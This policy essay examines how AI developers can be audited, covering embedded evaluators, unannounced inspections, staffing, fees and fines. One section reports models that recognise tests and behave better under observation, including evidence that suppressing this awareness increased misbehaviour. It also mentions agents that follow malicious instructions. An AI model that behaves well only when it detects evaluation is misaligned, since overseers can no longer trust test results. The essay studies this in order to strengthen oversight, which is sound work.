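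In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

CAISI's harshest public reports concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could download the model, test it and publish the result without anyone's permission. It tests unreleased American models only if their developers agree.

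President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the National Security Agency a larger role but left early access voluntary, so no examiner gained a right to enter a company. The order's results are also hard to judge because of the pause in CAISI's public reports.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Developers know the dates of all these tests, which usually happen just before a release. Air pollution monitoring shows what can happen when the people being examined know the schedule.

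Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for fine particles sampled the air only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on sampled and unsampled days. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn, so lower weekend activity could not explain a difference.

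The air held about 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. The gap was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was in danger of breaking the federal standard. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped time the cuts in pollution. The average gap is small, and satellites measure particles near the ground imperfectly. But the weather doesn't follow the agency's monitoring schedule, so changes in behavior are the most plausible cause.

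An AI developer has far more control over a model than a city has over its air. It can finish fixing a safeguard the week before a test and relax it afterwards, and staff may do something similar without any intention to deceive, because people tidy up when they expect visitors. Unannounced checks are the usual remedy. If a lapse lasts *d* days and examiners make *k* visits a year on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls within it is:

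1 − (1 − d/365)ᵏ

| Unannounced visits a year | Chance that one falls within a 30-day lapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 12 | 64% |
| 52 | 99% |

These figures hold only if the examiner recognizes the lapse on the day of the visit. If the company knows the dates and can correct the lapse in time, the chance of catching it is close to zero however many visits there are.

### Resident inspectors

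Stationing examiners permanently on site avoids the problem of scheduling visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

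Under the last rule, a nuclear plant must not tip off its workers about the inspector, whereas Apollo's agreement requires Apollo to tell OpenAI when an unapproved worker wants to talk. The difference comes from who wrote the rules, since the plant needs a federal license to operate and OpenAI invited its assessors in.

Resident inspectors still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had grown for years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. Similarly, about 110 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when a trading unit run partly from London lost more than $6 billion. None of them sat in that unit, because they were watching desks considered riskier.

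JPMorgan's examiners could at least have investigated the London unit if they had suspected trouble, but an evaluator whose contract lists the models and claims it may examine has to renegotiate before looking at anything else. For embedded evaluators, the right to follow an unexpected lead is probably more useful than a few extra staff.

Examiners who are always on site may also come to sympathize with the company. Edwards calls desks and badges for auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," and Chiodo cites Friday drinks as a risk. The nuclear regulator limits an inspector's stay at one site to seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, decided in 2014 to move some of its examiners out of the banks' offices after outside reviewers raised the same concern. Neither case shows how long an AI evaluator can stay before becoming too lenient.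 Two years would be a cautious limit for an individual, and a colleague outside the company who has never met the staff should review the resident evaluator's conclusions.

### Models that change every week

Developers keep changing models after release, and they change internal models even more often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A mature system would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review big changes as they happen, and monitor fast-changing matters automatically.

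This would have prevented one kind of gap in New York's law, which requires a public report at release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay listed on METR's *Updates* page, explains why testing before release is inadequate. The three internal models in METR's November data illustrate the problem, since Anthropic's staff were already using such models for research.

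Regulators would have to define which changes trigger a review. Developers will naturally propose a threshold for the size of each update, which is easy to stay under. If weekly updates each improve a model's score on a dangerous task by 1%, no single update looks important, but after a year the score is 68% higher (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68). Regulators should instead measure change from the last version an examiner tested. They should also count changes to the system around the model, such as new tools or permission to act without approval, which can raise the risk while the weights stay the same.

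Faster progress also shortens the useful life of an audit. If METR is right that progress has accelerated 1.9 times, as much change now happens between yearly examinations as used to happen in 23 months. To match the old yearly standard, an examiner would have to come about every six months.

Some checks are better automated than done in person. A company's servers could send the regulator the digital fingerprint of each model in use, the date it went into service and its results on a fixed set of tests. An embedded evaluator would look into any model without results and any result that had changed sharply. The data could be falsified at the source, as happened with air monitors in Xi'an, so the evaluator should sometimes check it against the servers themselves.

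### Models that recognize a test

Even when an examination is kept secret from the company, the model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which UK AISI and Apollo Research had helped to evaluate, showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of automated scenarios. In August 2026 Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the identity of the person a model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees, Krywko reports. Older models sometimes mentioned the person in their written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that newer ones no longer do, so an examiner can't simply read the transcript to find out whether the person's identity affected the model's behavior.

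The previous arithmetic for clean audits shows how much this could matter. If examiners run *n* tests, see no misbehavior, and the model recognizes a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in them, the highest rate of misbehavior that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n(1 − q)))

After 299 clean tests, the limit is 1% if the model recognizes none of them as tests. If it recognizes 13%, the limit rises only to 1.1%. If it recognizes 90%, only about 30 tests count and the limit is 9.5%. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what share of tests (*q*) a current model recognizes.

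Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when they don't expect to be watched. This requires access to company records of real use, which raises privacy problems when those records include customers' conversations. Internal use is easier to sample because the users are the company's own engineers. Steinhardt objects that sampling finds problems only after they have happened. The objection is fair for catastrophic risks, but a model that attempts something dangerous usually has many smaller opportunities first, and sampling could catch it misbehaving then.

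Examiners can also study a model's internals. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity inside Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that it was being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing them. An examiner limited to queries could not have run that experiment. If a model may behave differently when observed, examiners should therefore have access to its internals before anyone claims it is safe.

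### Private and state examiners inside the company

Only a state can give an examiner a right of access, but few have done so. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to require access to models since August 2026. UK AISI and CAISI have relied on developers' consent, as METR does, and New York's officials cannot inspect at all. A legislature could also give private examiners this right by requiring companies to admit them as a condition of doing business, as nuclear rules do for federal inspectors. Without such a law, both government and private examiners need the company's continued consent.

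Governments have a clearer advantage in handling secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Claude models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024. A private evaluator without clearance could not learn which answers were dangerous. Private groups may also be easier targets for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public AI models from METR and used up a large amount of METR's credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Governments lose secrets too, so both private evaluators and officials should do the most sensitive work on the AI company's premises.

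Private evaluators have started faster than government ones. Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators on September 12, and METR's six were in place by October 15, whereas the European AI Office received its powers over general-purpose models two years after the AI Act came into force. This comparison makes private evaluation look somewhat better than it is, because a company can admit evaluators whenever it likes, and CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Each company negotiates separately and can walk away if it dislikes the terms.

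Private evaluators have also published more about American developers this year. In the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR announced that the company's research was accelerating and that the company had played this down (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). CAISI had been silent since the summer on its government's orders. UK AISI's record is better, which suggests that the problem is less state testing itself than politicians' power to block publication of the results.

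METR's freedom depends on a contract, though, and Anthropic decided what to black out. A statute could set the same terms for every examiner, private or public. The company would have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to request redactions. A regulator would rule on disputed ones, and the public would be told how much is missing. The examiner would send the full report to the regulator on the day it was finished, before the company could edit it.

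## Staffing the checks and paying for them

A right to enter a company is of little use without enough people to exercise it. Auditing frontier AI takes a few rare specialists, while auditing lower-risk systems takes many ordinary auditors. This difference affects who should employ and pay the auditors.

### Hundreds of examiners

Stein and colleagues considered which audits a government should do and estimated how many staff it would need. They counted the audit staff at the American agencies in their case studies, then scaled each count to the size of the American advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

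| Regime | Auditing staff at the agency | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Government officials do much of the auditing in nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices, where the scaled staffing figures range from 100 to 2,000. Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI stays as risky and concentrated as it looked in 2024.

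Scaling by revenue produces odd results. Forty nuclear specialists become at least 1,250 only because the study divides them by the revenue of a small industry, which is $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion a year if the scaling is proportional. If AI revenue doubled, every estimate would double, even if the same six developers trained the same number of models. The researchers call the figures rough first approximations and accept that an industry's size may not match its need for audits.

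With so few companies, counting the tests is a better way to estimate staffing. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits will need up to a dozen people for a single threat. Six developers might need 96 sets of tests a year. If each set occupied a dozen people for a month, the work would take 96 full-time staff, and if each took three months, 288. The estimate is still roughly in the hundreds, but it now depends on how long a proper test takes, which examiners can measure.

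### What the institutes have

No government has that many people testing frontier models. UK AISI came closest in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only some supervised general-purpose models, and many promoted AI research and its use in industry. CAISI had a few dozen people at most and a $10 million budget.

The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for 250 people, which is within the range that Stein and colleagues suggest. But an authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. The money would also have had to cover writing guidelines and standards.

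The private evaluators are no larger. METR and Apollo Research each had fewer than about 50 people in 2025. METR has six people inside Anthropic, so the same arrangement at all six developers would take 36 people, probably most of its technical staff. Consulting firms such as Accenture have hundreds of thousands of employees, but hardly any of those employees have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

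### The queue for European medical devices

Two large programs have legally required more audits than accredited auditors could supply. In Europe, the rules that followed the PIP breast implant scandal required every notified body for medical devices to apply for approval again, and manufacturers to have their existing products recertified under stricter requirements. Only 18 notified bodies had approval in 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association. The number reached 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By early 2026 there were 53, counting those that certify only diagnostic tests, according to a survey by Gesundheit Österreich (2026) for the European Commission.

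The transition was supposed to end in May 2024. In March 2023, with thousands of devices at risk of losing their certificates, the EU postponed the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others.

The queue is still long. By October 2025 manufacturers had submitted 33,175 applications and notified bodies had issued 17,549 certificates, according to Commission figures quoted by Chen (2026), a consultant to device companies. The difference of about 15,600 overstates the queue because it includes applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that when a device itself needed review, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract and 29% took 19 to 24 months.

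More auditors would solve only part of this problem. On average, the manufacturer held the file for 58% of the time, and the most common reason for refusal was an incomplete application. The number of notified bodies is also a poor measure of capacity. Only two of Team-NB's 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

The EU has now set maximum times for each stage of a notified body's work. I3CGLOBAL's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days to review the application and sign the contract, 120 for the quality system audit, 90 for the technical documents and 20 for the decision. If the stages run one after another, they add up to 260 days, or about eight and a half months. The whole process usually takes 13 to 18 months, and notified bodies hold the file for 42% of that time, or about five and a half to seven and a half months. If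 the limits count only the notified body's own time, most notified bodies already meet them, and manufacturers may notice little change.

Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, which usually run to a few hundred euros an hour, but delay and paperwork also cost manufacturers money. More than half of the device companies in the EU have cut their product range to cope with the rules, according to a study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* (2026). Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe or obsolete, but others were presumably useful devices that sold too few units to justify a new certificate.

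The main lesson for AI is that it takes time to build a supply of auditors. The number of notified bodies took two years to double from 18 to 36, even though those organizations already knew how to audit device makers. California's criteria for AI auditors are due in May 2027, eight months before the first yearly audits are due in Illinois. Half a dozen audits will not cause a queue of thousands, but eight months is very little time to create a new kind of auditor.

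### The Pentagon's cybersecurity audits

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was supposed to check whether American defense contractors protect sensitive information. The Pentagon had long relied on contractors to report their own compliance. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found violations at all ten, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

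CMMC divides the work by the sensitivity of the data. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Those with controlled unclassified information, such as many engineering drawings, would mostly hire an accredited private assessor every three years. Government assessors examine the few contractors with the most critical data, and they also examine every private assessment firm before it can start work. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI.

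The Pentagon published its cost estimates in the Federal Register (2024).

| Private assessment, first year | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's fee | $31,234 (120 hours) | $52,056 (200 hours) |
| Contractor's own preparation and reporting | $70,518 | $60,289 |
| Total | $101,752 | $112,345 |

The auditor's fee is less than a third of the cost of an audit for a small contractor and less than half for a larger one. The rest pays for managers, technicians and outside advisers to prepare the evidence and answer questions. Free government examiners would therefore save companies much less than the full cost.

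The estimates leave out the security work because contractors have had to meet the standard since 2017. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA), which counted more costs, estimated $593,800 per certification, or $388,600 for small firms allowed to assess themselves. By the SBA's figures, dropping the outside assessor saves about a third, and most of the cost comes from meeting the standard.

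#### Too few assessors, or too few applicants

In December 2025, a month after the rollout began, the program had 92 authorized assessor firms and 633 certified assessors for an industry of about 200,000 companies. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the Pentagon had not worked out how to handle a shortage of assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. Government examiners were part of the bottleneck, since another 14 firms were waiting to be examined. By August 2026 the program had more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits them.

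Nobody publishes the number of contractors waiting for CMMC certification. The Cyber AB counts about 2,000 certified since early 2025, and Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* (2026) estimates that more than 80,000 need certification. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, says a shortage of assessors has driven up prices. But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* calculates that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 and had the capacity for 1,496. Most contractors were not ready, so assessors spent their time on advice and practice assessments.

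These companies sell assessments or help with them, so all their figures need checking. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* projects a peak of about 16,000 certifications a year. At the Pentagon's figure of 120 to 200 hours per certification, and 1,600 working hours a year per assessor, that peak would require 1,200 to 2,000 people. The program already had 1,100 certified assessors and more than 2,000 certified professionals who can assist them. It could probably have handled evenly spread demand, but not tens of thousands of contractors applying just before a deadline.

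On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required private assessments from November 10, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. A September 3 memo directed contracting officers to remove the requirement from their contracts. Self-assessments continue, and the pause was still in place on November 18, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the program. The task force reviewing CMMC has outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

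The pause hurts firms that trained assessors at the government's request. The Cyber AB, which depends on the program, told the Pentagon that these firms could not survive another long break. AI auditors face a similar risk, because Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement before it takes effect. A firm that doubts the requirement will last has little reason to spend two years training specialists for it. Legislators who want a private market should settle the audit requirement early, then phase companies in by group so they don't all apply at once.

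### Two estimates

Suppose a government assigns twelve examiners to each of six frontier developers and budgets $400,000 a year for each examiner:

6 × 12 × $400,000 = $28.8 million

A budget of $400,000 per examiner is realistic for a government. Ordinary federal pay is capped at about $200,000, and the Pentagon's CMMC estimate adds 51% for benefits and overhead, which brings the cost to $302,000. That leaves almost $100,000 per examiner for computing, travel and training. The salary would not match what the labs pay, but even if the government had to spend $1 million per examiner, the team would cost only $72 million.

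Seventy-two people may not be enough, though. Each developer would need 16 sets of tests a year, so its twelve examiners could spend nine person-months on each set only if they never looked at security, records or internal use. A team of 300 could cover the tests and those other areas for $120 million.

Now suppose that a law requires a yearly audit of 5,000 lower-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools and customer service agents, at $100,000 each:

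5,000 × $100,000 = $500 million

The Pentagon assumed a rate of $260 an hour for assessors in CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. At that rate, a $100,000 audit would take 384 hours. The 5,000 audits would therefore take 1.92 million hours, or 1,200 auditors working full time for a year. CMMC took six years to certify 1,100 assessors.

The frontier team suits the state because it is small, its work is sensitive and a mistake could be catastrophic. Its examiners also have to learn six companies in depth, and competing firms could reuse little of that knowledge with other clients. Private auditors suit the 5,000 systems because they would repeat similar procedures at thousands of companies in different industries, and a missed fault would usually do limited harm. Private firms could also hire as demand grew, without waiting for a legislature to approve each increase,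 and a firm with hundreds of clients could afford to lose one.

A private audit market still needs public money to check the audits. If officials repeated 20% of the audits in full, those 1,000 repeats would require 240 people and cost $100 million, more than three times as much as the 72 frontier examiners. Repeating only selected parts of each audit, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, would cost much less.

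This division depends mostly on the number of companies. If 100 companies crossed the frontier threshold, assigning twelve examiners to each would take 1,200 people, as many as the 5,000 audits require. If lawmakers narrowed the 5,000 systems to the 300 most consequential, 72 auditors could check them all, and a government team would be practical. The severity of possible harm could also change the division, since a cheap system that controls a power grid may deserve a government examiner. Politics could change it too, because a private team would be safer than a government team whose superiors suppress its findings. Once tests for a frontier risk become standard, accredited firms can run them.

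### Who pays for the public side

General taxes are the simplest way to pay for government examiners. They suit a service that protects everyone, and they keep the examiners from depending on the companies for their income. But a legislature can cut the budget in any year, and a team examining frontier AI would compete for money with programs whose benefits voters can see.

Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois may instead charge large developers pro rata fees, and that New York will do the same. If a state charged six developers equally for the 72 examiners, each would pay $4.8 million a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating reactor about $5 million a year.

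"Pro rata" could also mean in proportion to revenue. An equal share of $4.8 million is almost 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.02% for one that earns $20 billion. Charging by revenue is fairer to the smaller developer, though it makes the agency depend on one or two companies for most of its income. A fee per model would follow the workload more closely, but developers could then save money by describing a new model as an update.

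Fees can weaken an agency in two ways. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which began supervising Countrywide in 2007, relied on payments from the lenders it supervised, so it gained income when a lender switched to it. State AI offices are less exposed to this problem because a developer operating in both Illinois and New York owes both fees. Companies can also bargain over what they get for their money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration for reviews, and the agency has agreed to deadlines that it renegotiates with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although the agency disputed the data. A law on AI fees should set the amount and not let developers negotiate how quickly examiners finish.

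The surcharge on audit fees that California's panel proposed for CalCompute would raise very little from frontier audits. If six developers each spent $5 million a year on auditors, a 10% surcharge would bring in $3 million. To raise much more, it would have to cover the thousands of smaller audits too, which would put the cost on smaller companies.

Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees. One practical version would use taxes to pay for a permanent core of examiners and fees to pay for the extra work as developers train more models. The agency would then lose only part of its staff if its budget were cut or a developer left.

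### Small companies

An audit has large fixed costs, so it burdens a small company more. By the Pentagon's figures, the first CMMC assessment costs a small contractor $101,752, about $10,600 less than it costs a larger one. That is more than $20,000 per employee in a five-person firm and about $225 per employee in a firm of 500. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of one five-person company told Congress in November that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes.

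Exempting small companies would leave weapon designs exposed, because a design stolen from a small supplier is as useful to a thief as one stolen from a large supplier. Contractors at the hearing mostly asked the government to narrow what they must protect. The Pentagon and its main contractors often label whole sets of documents as sensitive when only a few pages are, so suppliers must secure every system that touches them. The witnesses asked for accurate labels and for shared secure workspaces, so that each small firm would not have to build its own. CSIS suggests ten-year loans and points to state grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon.

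The frontier AI laws already spare small developers through their revenue thresholds. The burden would fall on small companies that use lower-risk systems, and auditing each product once, at the company that makes it, would reduce that burden. If 100 employers use the same hiring software, one $100,000 audit costs $1,000 per employer. Each employer would still need a cheaper check of its own settings and data, because a fair tool can give biased results when someone sets the wrong cut-off.

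Large customers can undo such limits. CSIS reports that main contractors have increasingly applied the security requirements for controlled unclassified information to small suppliers whose work did not need that information, because the contractors weren't sure what data they might share later. After the pause, only 23% of main contractors in a survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, said they were relaxing their requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). A bank or hospital buying AI could plausibly also demand an audit the law does not require. Regulators could discourage this by stating clearly which systems do not need one.

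### One audit for several laws

Developers and regulators could both save money if one audit served several laws. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, for example, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system already serves regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan. The regulators jointly assess the auditing organizations, but each decides what to do with an audit's findings. The American regulator accepts the audit in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect when it suspects a problem.

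California, New York and Illinois have similar enough laws to make a shared audit workable. All three require a published safety framework and incident reports, so the Illinois auditor will examine much of what the other two states need. Suppose an audit for one state costs $2 million, of which $1.4 million covers work common to all three. Separate audits would cost $6 million, while one shared audit with three supplements would cost $1.4 million + 3 × $0.6 million = $3.2 million. New York and Illinois could also stop charging the same developers for two offices to read the same framework.

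Sharing audits works less well when they cover different things. CMMC lets contractors rely on cloud services already approved under FedRAMP. The Cyber AB complains that a contractor must decide whether its supplier counts as a cloud service, then check whether the approval is valid and, if it isn't, read through a large body of evidence that the service is equivalent. An ISO 42001 certificate would cause similar confusion if a state accepted it as evidence about a model's dangerous abilities, which the certifier may never have tested. Regulators should therefore agree on which specific checks count under each law, down to the model version and date.

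If three states share one audit and it misses a fault that three separate auditors might have caught, all three states will rely on the same false pass. They could use part of the $2.8 million saved in the example above to have a second team repeat the most important tests.

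## Acting on what the checks find

A company that breaks a safety rule on purpose has usually decided that it can accept the consequences. Checks deter it only if a bad result would hurt it more than the breach would benefit it, and bigger companies benefit more from a breach.

### What a fine has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money complies when:

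chance of being checked × chance that the check reveals the breach × penalty > what the breach saves

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, and expects its next model to raise revenue by 10%. Skipping the last safety tests to release the model a week early would bring in about $96 million. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028, so the chance of a check is close to 1. If the auditor has an even chance of noticing the missing tests, the expected fine for a first violation is at most:

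1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000

The breach pays almost 200 times over. Better auditors can't change that, because even certain detection would only double the expected fine.

The EU can impose much larger fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the limit is about $1.5 billion.

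| | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of a fine needed to deter the $96 million breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | Even 100% is too low |
| Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 31.5 minutes | Even 100% is too low |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 6.4% |

Illinois's attorney general could try to count several violations at once. Ten violations would cost the developer up to $28 million, which it earns in about five hours. The fines would match the EU's limit only at about 500 violations. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one and paying the $1 million fine. From the second year, the fine would be $3 million, so the audit would be cheaper if it still cost less than that.

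Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, but this one was roughly 0.25% of the yearly turnover of Google's parent company. A fine in the same proportion would cost the example developer about $125 million, and the chance of a fine would have to reach 77% to deter the early release.

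### Losses beyond the fine

The penalty in the formula should include everything a company loses when a breach comes to light, and the fine is often the smallest part. Boeing paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million in 2021 for deceiving regulators about the 737 MAX. It had already estimated the cost of grounding the aircraft at more than $18 billion. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam predicts that an order to stop using a system until it complies may hurt a company more than a one-time fine.

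Damage to a company's reputation depends on who suffers from the breach. Jonathan Karpoff and co-authors found in 2008 that companies caught misstating their accounts, which cheats the investors who price their shares, lost 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. Pollution mostly harms strangers, and in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental rules, Karpoff and other co-authors found that market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation added little to the loss.

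Catastrophic AI risk looks more like pollution than like a data leak. A customer whose data leaks has a reason to leave, but a customer who uses a model to write software loses nothing when the developer skips a test for biological weapons. Legislators should therefore not count on damage to a developer's reputation to make up for a small fine.

Lawsuits are a more serious threat. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. But nobody can collect more than a company is worth, so a developer worth $500 billion would lose no more by causing $5 trillion of damage than by causing $500 billion. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, while a fine for skipping a test can come before it.

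Government contracts give officials another way to punish a breach. A contractor that lies to the US government about its compliance can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. An insider who reports the lie receives a share of that money, which makes detection more likely.

### Two experiments with inspections

In the formula, a check works as a threat, but more checks do not always produce more compliance. The Gujarat regulator in the audit experiment also let researchers change its own inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation. But the regulator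 did not find more extreme polluters (plants emitting at least five times the legal limit), and compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator's officials had already been concentrating inspections on the plants they expected to be the dirtiest. Those plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on a mathematical model, since the experiment did not compare the two directly. The researchers also concluded that the officials knew too little about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

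California's experiment had a more encouraging result. The state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or sales, or put companies out of business.

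Part of the difference comes from what each study measured. The Californian study compared a random inspection with no random inspection, while the Indian study added random inspections to a system that already sent officials to the worst plants.

The consequences of a bad finding also differed. As in the audit experiment, only extreme polluters in Gujarat risked heavy penalties, so a plant slightly over the limit could ignore a citation. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection. California's inspectors could fine an employer for a much smaller fault and set a date for fixing it. An employer can also fit a guard to a saw more cheaply than a textile plant can treat its wastewater, and some employers probably hadn't noticed the hazard until the inspector pointed it out. Neither study tested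 these explanations against each other.

The Californian result does not show that random inspections are better than targeted ones. In a 2023 study of federal workplace inspections, the same three researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would help most.

An AI regulator can examine all six frontier developers, so it only has to choose which models, records and dates to check. It should base most of those choices on incident reports, whistleblowers' claims and odd test results. It should make a smaller share, perhaps a fifth, at random, because otherwise developers can learn what attracts attention and officials can't find problems they didn't suspect.

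### From a bad finding to a penalty

| Arrangement | Who learns of the fault | Strongest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU notified body, for some high-risk AI | The provider, and the national authority if the body refuses or withdraws a certificate | The provider cannot legally sell the system |
| Illinois audit | The developer, then the state in redacted form | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
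| New York monitoring | The developer, which must report incidents itself | The same fines as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | The government and the developer at the same time | The commerce secretary suspends development |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Withdrawal or recall of the model, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover |

Withholding a certificate is a strong penalty only where the law requires the certificate. A developer that loses a voluntary one, such as ISO 42001, can keep selling its models, though it may lose customers who ask for the certificate. For high-risk systems that need certification, the state doesn't have to win a case against the company, because selling without the certificate is illegal.

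When national authorities in the EU find a formal fault in a high-risk system, such as a missing registration, they first give the provider a deadline to fix it. If the fault persists, they must restrict, ban, recall or withdraw the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page.

The Illinois process is slower and gives officials less to work with. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the copy of the audit report sent to the attorney general may be redacted too. The developer keeps the full version and can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, so the auditor's files may not contain the evidence either. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must sue to do so. Officials may therefore have to decide whether to sue before they have seen the key evidence.

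### Should auditors report to the state?

The American defense contractor MORSECORP shows what can go wrong when only the client hears the result. In 2021 it told the Pentagon that its cybersecurity score was 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant correctly told the company that the score was −142, but had no duty to tell anyone else. The company did not correct the score it had reported until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

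Auditors in some other industries already have such a duty. Since 1995, an auditor that finds a serious illegal act at an American public company has had to report it to the board if management does not deal with it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it does not, the auditor must resign or send its own report to the agency. Accredited auditors of foreign food producers must notify the Food and Drug Administration at once if they find a serious risk to public health.

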